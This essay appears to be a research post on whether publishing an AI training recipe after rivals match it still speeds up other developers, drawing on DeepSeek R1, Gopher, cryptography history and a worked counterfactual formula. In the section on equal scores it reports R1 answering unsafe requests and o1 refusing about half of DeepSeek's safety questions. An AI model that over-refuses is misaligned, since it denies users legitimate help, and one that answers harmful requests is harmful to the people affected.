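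Their main contribution was to measure which techniques keep working as a developer spends more on reinforcement learning. The study used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that a model's pass rate on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computing used so far, *R₀* is the pass rate at the start and *R_C* is the pass rate after using *C*. *A* is the ceiling on the pass rate, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of computing that brings half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 0.31 and its ceiling is 0.61, the total possible gain is 0.30. When *C* equals *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the model has made half of that gain, so its pass rate is 0.46. Further training brings the pass rate closer to 0.61 but never past it, so to do better the developer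 has to change something that raises the ceiling.

In one early comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, a fix that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had already published. Several other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Removing any single component from the finished recipe changed the ceiling little and mostly slowed training. For their largest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, the curve they fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

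The ingredients of ScaleRL were already public, but nobody had published a test of how they performed together at this scale. Khatri and colleagues published the formulas and many of the settings, but the only code they announced was a small program for fitting the curves. A developer who wanted to use the recipe would still have to build the training system.

Microsoft AI published later still, in June 2026. Its report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, is more than 100 pages long and describes the first reasoning model from its new development process. Microsoft trained the model without using the outputs of other companies' models, and it solved 97.0% of the 2025 AIME problems. The report covers the architecture, the data mixture, the reinforcement learning recipe and the computing system, as well as designs that Microsoft rejected. For example, putting experts in every layer looked about as efficient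 as putting them in every second layer in terms of calculations, but was clearly worse in terms of training time.

Microsoft trained three specialists by reinforcement learning, one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by training a model on their written answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert judged this closer to the recipe for DeepSeek's R1 than to the one for V4, so Microsoft was publishing a recipe similar to one that had been public for about seventeen months. It is unclear when Microsoft got the method working, but it had no lead in reasoning models to protect in the meantime. Microsoft described its training text by source, including licensed material, so anyone reproducing the work would presumably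 have to collect and clean a similar set.

Other followers publish newer ideas just as quickly. In January 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi described multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a way of merging specialist models. A student model writes its own answers, and a specialist in the relevant subject corrects its choice of each token. DeepSeek had extended the method to more than ten specialists by April, and Nvidia had done the same by June, according to Interconnects. These companies described the method alongside their new models instead of waiting until it no longer gave them an advantage. Much of what the public knows about training reasoning models comes from companies like these, but their openness is weak evidence about what happens when a leader publishes a method it has withheld.

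### DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher

An older case from DeepMind comes closer to withholding a method and then publishing it. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, by December 2020. It published nothing about the model until December 2021, when *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described it. The model's date is public only because the paper lists it in a standard information sheet at the back.

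Part of that year went into testing and writing. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study, Ben Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published nine months earlier and that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months. He thinks both companies were partly trying to delay wide access to a powerful model, and that both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. He did not quantify the effect, and he describes much of his case study data as highly uncertain.

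DeepMind probably published its Gopher paper in December 2021 while it was still ahead of its rivals on most tests. Gopher beat the best published results for language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Rivals had already built models on a similar scale. Rae and colleagues mention two large models that had appeared since GPT-3, Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters and one with 530 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had announced. GPT-3 had also made the main idea public before Gopher existed.

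In the paper, Rae and colleagues gave the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the mixture of training text, which was 48% web pages from their own collection and 27% books. They kept back the weights, the dataset and the software they used to clean it.

The delay also seems to have made the paper more useful to other developers. DeepMind had saved memory by storing Gopher's parameters in a less precise number format, but it later discovered that many updates were too small to register in that format, so parts of the network stopped learning properly. Rae and colleagues explained the mistake and recommended keeping a more precise copy of the parameters for the updates. A paper published soon after training might well have passed on the original method without the warning. A company that waits can keep learning about its method, so a late paper may contain more than the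 competitor it was waiting for had discovered.

### Two secrets from cryptography

Government secrecy has produced much longer delays. In two cases from cryptography, governments disclosed their work after public research had covered it in full.

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful attack on this type of cipher, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses pairs of messages with a particular difference, has them encrypted, and looks at how the results differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out parts of the key. IBM designed DES to resist the attack. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency,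 IBM kept the attack and the cipher's design rules secret.

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. They used it to break several other ciphers, and noticed that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers at IBM, confirmed in IBM's research journal that this resistance was intentional, and listed the design rules. He said little about what the NSA had known.

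Coppersmith's article gave attackers almost nothing new, because Biham and Shamir had already explained the attack in detail. It mostly helped people deciding whether to trust DES. Critics had long suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables that scramble the data, and the article gave them evidence that the designers had chosen those tables to make the cipher stronger. Designers of new ciphers could also use the article's design rules, though they could already test their own designs with Biham and Shamir's methods.

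The British case concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a way of agreeing on a shared key in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, the best-known version, in 1977.

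GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, when web browsers were already using public-key cryptography to protect payments. Cocks's method was a special case of RSA. In both, the sender raises the message to a power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large public number. Cocks used that public number as the power, while RSA allows a more convenient choice. The disclosure therefore added nothing to what engineers could already learn from textbooks about protecting messages, but it established who had been first. Three people who had been unable to discuss their work also received credit for it, although one of them, Ellis, had died a few weeks earlier.

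### Why the cryptography disclosures changed so little

| Case | Publisher had it by | Others matched it by | Published | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis, IBM | 1974 | 1990 | 1994: design rules for DES | Most of what the NSA knew |
| Public-key cryptography, GCHQ | 1970 to 1974 | 1976 to 1977 | 1997: the original discoveries | GCHQ's other cryptographic work |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | Similar size by late 2021, but probably not equal performance | December 2021: most of the recipe | Weights, dataset, cleaning software |
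| gpt-oss, OpenAI | September 2024 for o1's method, unknown for o3's | January 2025 for o1 in mathematics | August 2025: weights and architecture | Most of the reasoning recipe |
| R1's missing settings, DeepSeek | January 2025 | Partly matched by September 2025 | September 2025: settings and intermediate results | Training data and code |
| ScaleRL, Meta | Unknown | Most techniques already public | October 2025: recipe and measurements | Apparently the training code |
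| MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft | Unknown | January 2025 for a similar recipe | June 2026: a long technical report | Apparently the training data |

The third column gives the dates of open recipes for the cryptography cases and of comparable models for Gopher and o1. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of o1's method was in R1's open recipe, whereas IBM's and GCHQ's readers could make that check by comparing the old work with the published work.

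Cryptographic methods are also unusually easy to describe in full. Biham and Shamir's readers needed only mathematics and a computer, and RSA can be described on one page. A method for training a language model has many more parts, so a second account can easily include details the first left out, such as DeepSeek's clip ratio or DeepMind's warning about number formats.

Time also helped in GCHQ's case, because public-key cryptography had been in the open literature for two decades when the agency disclosed its work, and anyone who could use it had probably heard of it. Differential cryptanalysis had been public for only four years when Coppersmith published, but specialists had studied it intensively. DeepSeek, by contrast, released its missing settings while many developers were still trying to reproduce R1.

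These cases are the strongest historical evidence that publishing after being matched barely changes what others can do, but they are probably not typical. Governments decide which old secrets to release, and they have good reason to start with the harmless ones. If GCHQ had discovered a much faster version of RSA in 1973, it might still have kept that secret in 1997. An AI company has a similar incentive to start with the methods its rivals already know. But it usually has to guess what they know from how well their models perform, so it could easily reveal more than it intended.

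## How can the effect of a late publication be calculated?

A late publication can speed up only those developers who would otherwise have learned the method later, or never. To calculate its effect, a company has to estimate when each developer would have learned the method anyway, if at all. Shevlane and Dafoe call such knowledge "counterfactual possession". They were writing about would-be attackers, but the idea applies equally well to AI developers.

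Without the publication, a developer could still discover the method on its own, get it from someone who already has it, or read about it in another group's paper. A frontier lab might be two months from finding the method. A small start-up might never find it, but next year it might hire an engineer who used it at a larger company. The calculation for each developer should use the earliest date on which it would get the method in any of these ways.

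Readers also need time to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether readers will notice and understand the publication, and whether it contains everything they need or still requires a large investment. A developer's absorption time is the time it needs to turn a published method into a working model. If a developer could never afford the training run, its absorption time is infinite and the publication saves it no time.

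### A formula for the months saved

Suppose that developer *i* would have a working model based on the method in month *Tᵢ* if the company kept quiet. The company publishes in month *t*, and the developer needs *dᵢ* months to absorb the method, so it can have a working model in month *t* + *dᵢ*. The number of months it saves is

$$g_i = \max(0,\; T_i - t - d_i)$$

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The saving never falls below zero, because a developer that has nearly finished can ignore the publication and carry on with its own work.

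Both dates have to be when the developer has a working model. Suppose that without the publication, a developer would think of the method in month 5 and get it working in month 8. Using 5 for *T* would leave out those three months of building but still count the building time after the publication, so the calculation would underestimate the time saved.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extreme kinds of knowledge that fit this formula. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could make the discovery, so *T* is very late for almost everyone, and any reader who can use the knowledge gains a lot. In the "script kiddie" case, named after unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, using the knowledge takes almost no skill, so *d* is close to zero even for beginners. Recipes for training large language models are usually far from the script kiddie case, since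 a developer needs chips, data and experienced engineers to use them.

To find the total effect, the company multiplies each developer's saving by a weight and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

The weight *wᵢ* is how much a month saved by that developer matters for the harm in question. Someone worried about acceleration harm would give most weight to the developers that set the pace of frontier development. Someone worried about models released without safeguards might weight all developers equally, or give the least careful ones the most weight. The total is zero only if no developer with a positive weight saves any time, so showing that one rival saves no time establishes only that one term of the sum is zero.

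This sum leaves out the benefits. Publication can also save time for safety researchers and people who defend against misuse, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about these groups. A company can add up those savings separately and compare the two totals.

### An invented example with four developers

All the numbers in this example are made up. A leading company has a training method that nobody has published. In month 0, a rival catches up with it in both capability and knowledge. Without help, a close competitor would get the method working in month 2, a mid-sized company in month 8, and a small start-up in month 18. The leader could publish in month 0 or could have published six months earlier.

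| Developer | Has the method unaided | Absorption time | Saved if published in month −6 | Saved if published in month 0 | Influence on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rival | Month 0 | 1 month | 5 months | 0 months | 1 |
| Close competitor | Month 2 | 1 month | 7 months | 1 month | 1 |
| Mid-sized company | Month 8 | 2 months | 12 months | 6 months | 0.1 |
| Small start-up | Month 18 | 3 months | 21 months | 15 months | 0.01 |
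| **Total, equal weights** | | | **45** | **22** | |
| **Total, weighted by influence** | | | **13.41** | **1.75** | |

Publication in month 0 saves the start-up 18 − 0 − 3 = 15 months. For the matching rival, the subtraction gives 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, so it saves no time.

If the leader weights developers by their influence on the frontier, waiting six months reduces the effect by 87%, mostly because the matching rival loses five months of help and the close competitor loses six. With equal weights, the effect falls by only 51%. If only the start-up counts, it falls by 29%, from 21 to 15. Waiting for a rival to catch up therefore prevents most of the acceleration harm in this example, but much less of any harm from weaker developers.

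Publication can still have some effect well after parity. It stops helping the close competitor from month 1, the mid-sized company from month 6, and the start-up from month 15. With equal weights, publication in month 6 still saves nine months. Weighted by influence, it saves only 0.09 months, which a company worried mainly about the pace of AI could reasonably ignore.

A total of 1.75 means that the publication matters as much as saving 1.75 months for one developer with a weight of 1. It doesn't mean that AI will advance 1.75 months sooner. If that developer is waiting for new chips, for example, the saved months might not bring the frontier forward at all.

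Adding up the savings also requires care, because one developer's progress can change another's dates. Suppose the mid-sized company would have published its own version as soon as it finished in month 8. The start-up would then have had a working model in month 11, and the leader's publication in month 0 would save the start-up 8 months instead of 15.

### What changes when the rival publishes too

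Now suppose the matching rival posts an equally good open recipe in month 0. The close competitor can then have a working model in month 1, the mid-sized company in month 2 and the start-up in month 3, whether or not the leader also publishes its recipe in month 0. The leader's publication saves nobody any time, so its calculated effect is zero whichever weights the leader chooses.

The rival's open recipe also changes the value of waiting. If the leader had published in month −6, it would have saved the matching rival five months and each of the others six, for a total of 23 with equal weights or 11.66 weighted by influence. Waiting until the open recipe appears reduces both totals to zero. Without the open recipe, the same wait left totals of 22 and 1.75.

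The result of zero assumes that the two recipes are equally good and equally complete. If the leader's version includes settings that the rival left out, as DeepSeek left out R1's clip ratio, publishing it can still shorten the work. Suppose those settings reduce the start-up's absorption time from three months to two, and the mid-sized company's from two months to one and a half. Publishing them in month 0 saves 1.5 months with equal weights, or 0.06 weighted by influence. If the leader publishes them in month 10, all four developers will already have finished, but a newcomer that starts that month can still save time, so a careful estimate has to allow for developers that don't exist yet.

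The effect also depends on whether developers noticed the first recipe, which is how Bostrom's attention hazard enters the calculation. If the start-up overlooked the rival's paper, its unaided date is still month 18, and reading the leader's paper saves it 15 months.

### How much one uncertain date can matter

A company that publishes once a rival's test scores match its own will probably set that rival's date at month 0. But the rival may have reached the same capability without knowing an equally good method. If it would need until month 6 to get one working, publication in month 0 saves it five months, and the total weighted by influence rises from 1.75 to 6.75. Publishing in month −6 would then have had an effect of 19.41, so waiting reduces the effect by 65% instead of 87%.

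A six-month error in the start-up's date would barely change the estimate of acceleration harm. If the start-up would have needed until month 24, the total weighted by influence would rise only from 1.75 to 1.81. A company worried about acceleration should therefore put most of its effort into finding out what its strongest rivals know, though they have good reason to hide it.

History is of limited help in estimating how long others would have taken to find a method themselves. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of papers from ICLR, a leading AI conference, found that simultaneous discoveries were about ten times rarer than in physics. This may be because AI researchers post their papers online so quickly. Once one group has posted a discovery, others working on the same idea may cite it and move on, so nobody learns when they would have finished. Or AI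 researchers may actually make the same discovery less often, in which case publication would usually save others more time. Unusually, DeepSeek and Moonshot presented similar methods on the same day, which showed that neither had needed the other's paper.

Developers' attempts to reproduce R1 provide some measured absorption times, but the dates on which they would have succeeded without R1 remain guesses, so a company should consider a range of dates. If the close competitor is equally likely to have a working model in month 0 or month 4, its average date is month 2, which gives a saving of one month. But publication in month 0 saves it nothing in the first case and three months in the second, so the expected saving is one and a half months. The average date gives too low an answer here because the formula sets negative savings to zero.

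For the same reason, even a small chance that a rival lacks the method can matter a lot. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the matching rival already has the method and a 10% chance that it would otherwise need until month 11 to get it. The most likely saving is zero, but the expected saving is 10% of ten months, or one month, which is as much as the close competitor gains in the original example.

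Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives an example of why the most likely outcome is a poor guide to action. Floodwater threatens a group of miners, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one gate saves ten if they are in the first shaft and none if in the second, while closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Parfit thinks the rescuers ought to close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save ten. A company deciding whether to publish likewise has to consider the unlikely cases in which its rival still lacks the method.

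### A model in which parity always means zero

Economists often describe the spread of knowledge with a simpler model of one leader and one follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses such a model to study whether two countries could agree to pause AI development. The follower's capability, *F<sub>B</sub>*, grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \text{own research} + \delta \max(F - F_B,\; 0)$$

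where *F* is the leader's capability. The last term is diffusion, the progress that the follower makes by learning from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap between them. In Gan's main scenario *δ* is 10.6%, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The model helps explain why a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its original lead. In a simplified version, the follower's own research adds a constant amount *a* each month and the gap is *G* when the leader stops. The follower catches up after

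$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. With constant research speed, diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress when the leader stops, 66% when half the gap remains and 28% when a tenth remains. At parity it supplies nothing.

Using this equation to defend late publication would assume the conclusion. When *F<sub>B</sub>* equals *F*, the last term is zero whatever the value of *δ*, even if the follower doesn't know the leader's method. Gan didn't design the model to settle whether late publication has an effect. The size of *δ* comes from assumptions about the follower's lag and how long it would take to catch up, and Gan says that diffusion's share of progress is implied by the model, not directly measured.

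The result depends on there being only two developers. Gan measures capability on an index from 0, a model that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose that the leader and the follower have both reached 0.50, and a third developer, which learns from the leader at the same rate, has reached 0.30. Diffusion adds nothing to the follower's progress. But it adds 10.6% of the 0.20 gap with the leader, or about 0.021 a month, to the third developer's progress, whether or not the follower has caught up.

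Even this larger model can't isolate the effect of a single publication, because *δ* covers every way of learning from the leader, which in practice would include leaks and staff changing jobs as well as papers. Someone would have to estimate how much the publication raises *δ* for each developer. Gan calculates that if better security halved *δ*, the follower would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that stopped. Secrecy can therefore matter a good deal while a gap remains.

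The leader in the model also learns nothing from the follower. That may be a reasonable simplification for a country far ahead, but it doesn't fit the release of R1, when the follower published.

### When several companies could each publish

The formula seems to give the wrong answer when more than one company is about to publish. Suppose that two of the four developers, the leader and the matching rival, both plan to post equally good recipes in month 0. If only one of them publishes, the other three developers save 22 months between them, and if both publish, the total is still 22. Each company can truthfully say that its own publication changes nothing because the other will publish anyway. Yet if neither published, the other developers would save nothing.

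Philosophers call an effect like this overdetermined, because each cause would have been enough without the other. In a 1984 book, Parfit argued that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of a single act, since people can together do harm that none of them does alone. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) says that this argument relied mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. On Parfit's view, the leader and the rival should each count the 22 months that they together save other developers.

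Parfit changed his mind, and in his 1988 draft he argued that when one person decides what to do, other people's actions are "part of the circumstances". If the rival is certain to publish, the leader can't prevent the 22 months by keeping quiet, and it would be strange for the leader to decide as if it could. The two companies together might have produced a better outcome, but neither can decide for the other.

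Petersson (2018) defends a similar view in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*. In his example, a journal rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. The author would have been better off if neither had, but neither reviewer could have saved the paper alone. Petersson concludes that neither reviewer harmed the author, because harming someone means making a difference for the worse. He adds that an act that made no difference can still be wrong, and that each person can still share responsibility for the result.

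Petersson applies the same test to the two reviews together. If the reviewers had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. Supposing that neither recommended rejection is a different change. The same is true of publication. The answer to "What if the two companies hadn't both published?" is zero, while the answer to "What if neither had published?" is 22. The first question fits two companies that decide separately, and the second fits a rule that would change both decisions at once.

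An effect of zero also gives the leader no reason to publish. Parfit points out that when restraint requires no sacrifice, people should choose it if there is even a slight chance that enough others will do the same, because it can't make the outcome worse and might improve it. To justify publishing, the leader needs some benefit, such as credit for its researchers or useful results for outside scientists.

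If publishing has benefits, keeping quiet while the rival publishes makes the outcome slightly worse. Suppose each publication brings 3 points of benefit and each month saved by another developer does 1 point of harm (these values are also invented). The table shows benefits minus harm.

| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader withholds** | 0 | −19 |
| **Leader publishes** | −19 | −16 |

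The best outcome is for both companies to withhold. But if the rival publishes, it is better for the leader to publish too, because the harm will happen anyway and the world gets the extra benefits. This is a coordination problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Withholding can be the better choice even if the rival is unlikely to keep quiet. If the chance that it will is *q*, the months saved by publishing make the expected outcome worse by 22*q* points, and the benefits make it better by 3 points. Withholding is better when *q* is above 3/22, or about 14%. A company that wants to publish first might be inclined to treat a 20% chance as zero, even though 20% is high enough to favor withholding.

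Parfit thought that people who share a goal could often solve such problems without talking, because the best outcome is the obvious one to aim for. AI companies are less likely to do so because they compete for staff and recognition. Each may prefer to publish even when the world would be better if both withheld.

### When to assess a shared rule

A company making a single decision about whether to publish should calculate the effect of that decision, including any influence on other companies, which may copy its policies. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of publishing the method, regardless of what the leader does. The leader's publication then saves other developers an expected 4.4 months (20% of 22). If withholding would instead persuade the rival to be more careful, lowering its chance of publishing to 40%, the leader's publication saves them an expected 13.2 months (60% of 22).

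Regulators, industry bodies that set policy for several companies, and companies choosing a standing policy for many future methods should compare whole rules instead. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what decision one would want across the whole field makes most sense in these cases. They also recommend judging a line of research by the methods it is likely to lead to, because a weakness that makes one paper seem harmless may soon disappear. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, critics said its text was too hard to direct for use in disinformation, but later research began to solve that problem.

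AI companies already compare themselves with competitors when they assess the risks of their models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers that an open model adds little risk if people can already get the same capabilities cheaply elsewhere. But it warns that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm the model could do later, since others can train it further. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six of thirteen organisations referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

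Williams and colleagues see two ways such policies could make the whole industry less safe. One careless company could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once, or a series of small increases in risk could go unnoticed until the total was large. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The effects of publications can add up in the same way. Suppose five labs each publish one missing detail, and each detail saves the start-up three months. Each lab compares its paper with everything already published and reports a small effect, but together the papers save the start-up fifteen months. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem for AI models. If developers keep comparing new models with the riskiest ones already available, each model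 can look safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The alternative is to compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023.

Unlike overdetermined savings, each of these small savings is real. Parfit illustrates the difference with a water cart for wounded men in a desert. If the cart has room, each added pint gives every man a little more to drink, even if he hardly notices. If the cart is full, an extra pint overflows. Repeating a complete and famous recipe is like adding water to a full cart, while publishing a missing setting is like adding it to a cart with room. A formula that looks at one publication at a time will count the missing setting's contribution correctly, as long as nobody rounds it down to zero.

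Asking what would happen if every company withheld a method is useful while the method is still secret. It doesn't help in deciding whether to publish a second copy of a public recipe, because a rule for the whole field can't make that recipe secret again. For a method that is still secret, the dates may need to be re-estimated before the sum is redone. The estimate that the start-up would work out the method unaided by month 18 assumes that it can keep learning from other companies' papers. If every company withheld its related methods, the start-up might need until month 30, and a publication in month 0 would then save it 27 months instead of 15.

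## Does a rival that has matched the result still learn from the method?

In the invented example with four developers, publication saved the matching rival no time because its method was already as good as the leader's. A real company usually sees only its rival's results. The rival may have matched the scores without the wider ability they are supposed to measure. It may have trained its model on answers from the leader's model, or used a different and more expensive method. Or it may have the same main idea but lack many of the details that make it work well. In each case, the rival could still learn something from a late publication.

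### Equal scores, unequal ability

R1 beat o1 by less than one point on the AIME mathematics problems, but the two models differed more elsewhere. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions to test how models handle requests involving crime, self-harm, discrimination and similar subjects. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them without an outside filter, compared with 9.0% for o1, partly because o1 refused to answer about half. On graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, about the same as o1, but the finished R1 scored only 71.5%. The model had apparently lost some scientific ability while DeepSeek was making it pleasant to use. If OpenAI knew how to avoid that loss, DeepSeek could have learned something from OpenAI's method even though the mathematics scores matched.

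Researchers try to avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one broader score. The research group Epoch AI uses one to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

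Epoch's standard for catching up is generous. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The 5% standard is reasonable for testing whether two models might be equal, but a company that used it to decide when to publish would tend to declare parity too soon.

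In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a simpler method. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days before its release a public closed model had first scored at least as well on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

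| Estimate | What counts as catching up | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Combined benchmark score | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Combined score not significantly lower | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026, stricter test | Higher combined score | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Equal length of task | 2026 | About 4.4 months |
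| Raschka, for R1 | Equal index score | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Equal index score | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka's figure for R1 is 130 days, and counting back that far from its release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 therefore scored no higher on this index than a model OpenAI released that day, although it narrowly beat the full o1, released in December, in mathematics. In January 2025, the AIME scores were good evidence of parity in competition mathematics, but the models as a whole were probably not equal.

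Epoch suspects the true gap is larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their scores on the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The gap also varies by subject. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had found the gap shrinking in cybersecurity.

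A lag in capability is also a poor measure of a lag in knowledge. Moonshot could know as much about training as Anthropic does and still trail it because it has fewer chips. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Moonshot was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic on far fewer resources, which suggests that it trains its models well. A leader might therefore be wrong to assume that an equal rival knows its method or that a trailing one doesn't.

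New private tests and unfamiliar practical tasks are the best way to find out whether a rival's ability is as broad as its scores suggest. If it isn't, publishing a method would help the rival most in the areas where it is weak. For example, a method for training on mathematics problems would do little for a rival that is weak at long office tasks.

### Judging parity in November 2024

These judgements look easier in hindsight. On 20 November 2024, two months before releasing R1, DeepSeek put a preview of the model online as a chatbot, without publishing its weights or a paper. The preview seemed better than o1-preview at mathematics, about equal at programming and weaker at other tasks. One person who spent a day testing it reported in an online discussion that it matched o1-preview on school competition problems but was noticeably worse at understanding a short story than the original GPT-4,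 which was then twenty months old.

People also disagreed about how far behind DeepSeek was. The gap was ten weeks if measured from the release of o1-preview. But one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly made its breakthrough in the summer of 2023 and had kept improving the method since. On that view, DeepSeek was perhaps six months to a year behind, or more than a year and a half behind if its approach turned out to be a dead end. Nobody outside the two companies could tell whether they used the same algorithm.

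Another commenter wondered why Google and Anthropic had not released reasoning models if a smaller Chinese company could build one. The two companies might have lacked the method, but they might also have been checking its safety or already using it internally to produce training data for their ordinary models. A leader has the same difficulty judging what its rivals know, since a company that has released nothing may still know a great deal.

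If OpenAI had wanted to publish o1's recipe as soon as somebody matched it, it would have been tempted to do so that week in November. But a careful estimate at the time would have had to allow that DeepSeek might already have an equally good method or might be many months from one. DeepSeek's paper and Mark Chen's reply settled part of the question in January, when they showed that the two companies shared some core ideas.

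### Learning from the leader's answers

A team in Shanghai showed that a developer can match a result without knowing the method. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained an open mathematics model with 72 billion parameters on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1 models. Their model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, while o1-preview solved 12 with answers of similar length. The team did this within ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement, using ordinary fine-tuning, and did not need to know OpenAI's reward rules, practice problems or training algorithm.

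A difference of one problem could easily be luck, and the comparison with o1-preview makes the copy look better than it should. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, points out that the copy had learned from o1-mini, a smaller model that also outperforms o1-preview on AIME. Huang and colleagues themselves reported that o1-mini solved 21 problems. They argued that a model trained this way is limited by its teacher, and that relying on the shortcut could leave researchers without the skills to make their own discoveries.

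A rival that depends on distillation might gain more from a late publication than any other rival with the same scores. With the training method, it could improve its model beyond the level of the leader's model and keep improving it even if the leader cut off its access. It would also learn how to repeat the process on subjects where the leader's model is weak.

### Did DeepSeek distill o1?

OpenAI and American officials have accused DeepSeek of this kind of copying since January 2025. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that month that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that Sacks gave no details and OpenAI declined to provide any evidence. OpenAI said only that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distill leading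 American models. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, but Nolan noted that the visible answers might have been enough to help train a rival. She added that OpenAI could find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

DeepSeek answered the accusation in its exchanges with *Nature*'s referees, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, including some with text written by other AI systems. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* adds that some pages held a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such material in the last phase of the base model's training.

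Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the reply was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. That is good evidence that DeepSeek could have reached its result honestly, though only its training records could settle whether it did. The effect of a publication depends more on whether it could have, and DeepSeek clearly understood a method that worked, whatever else went into R1.

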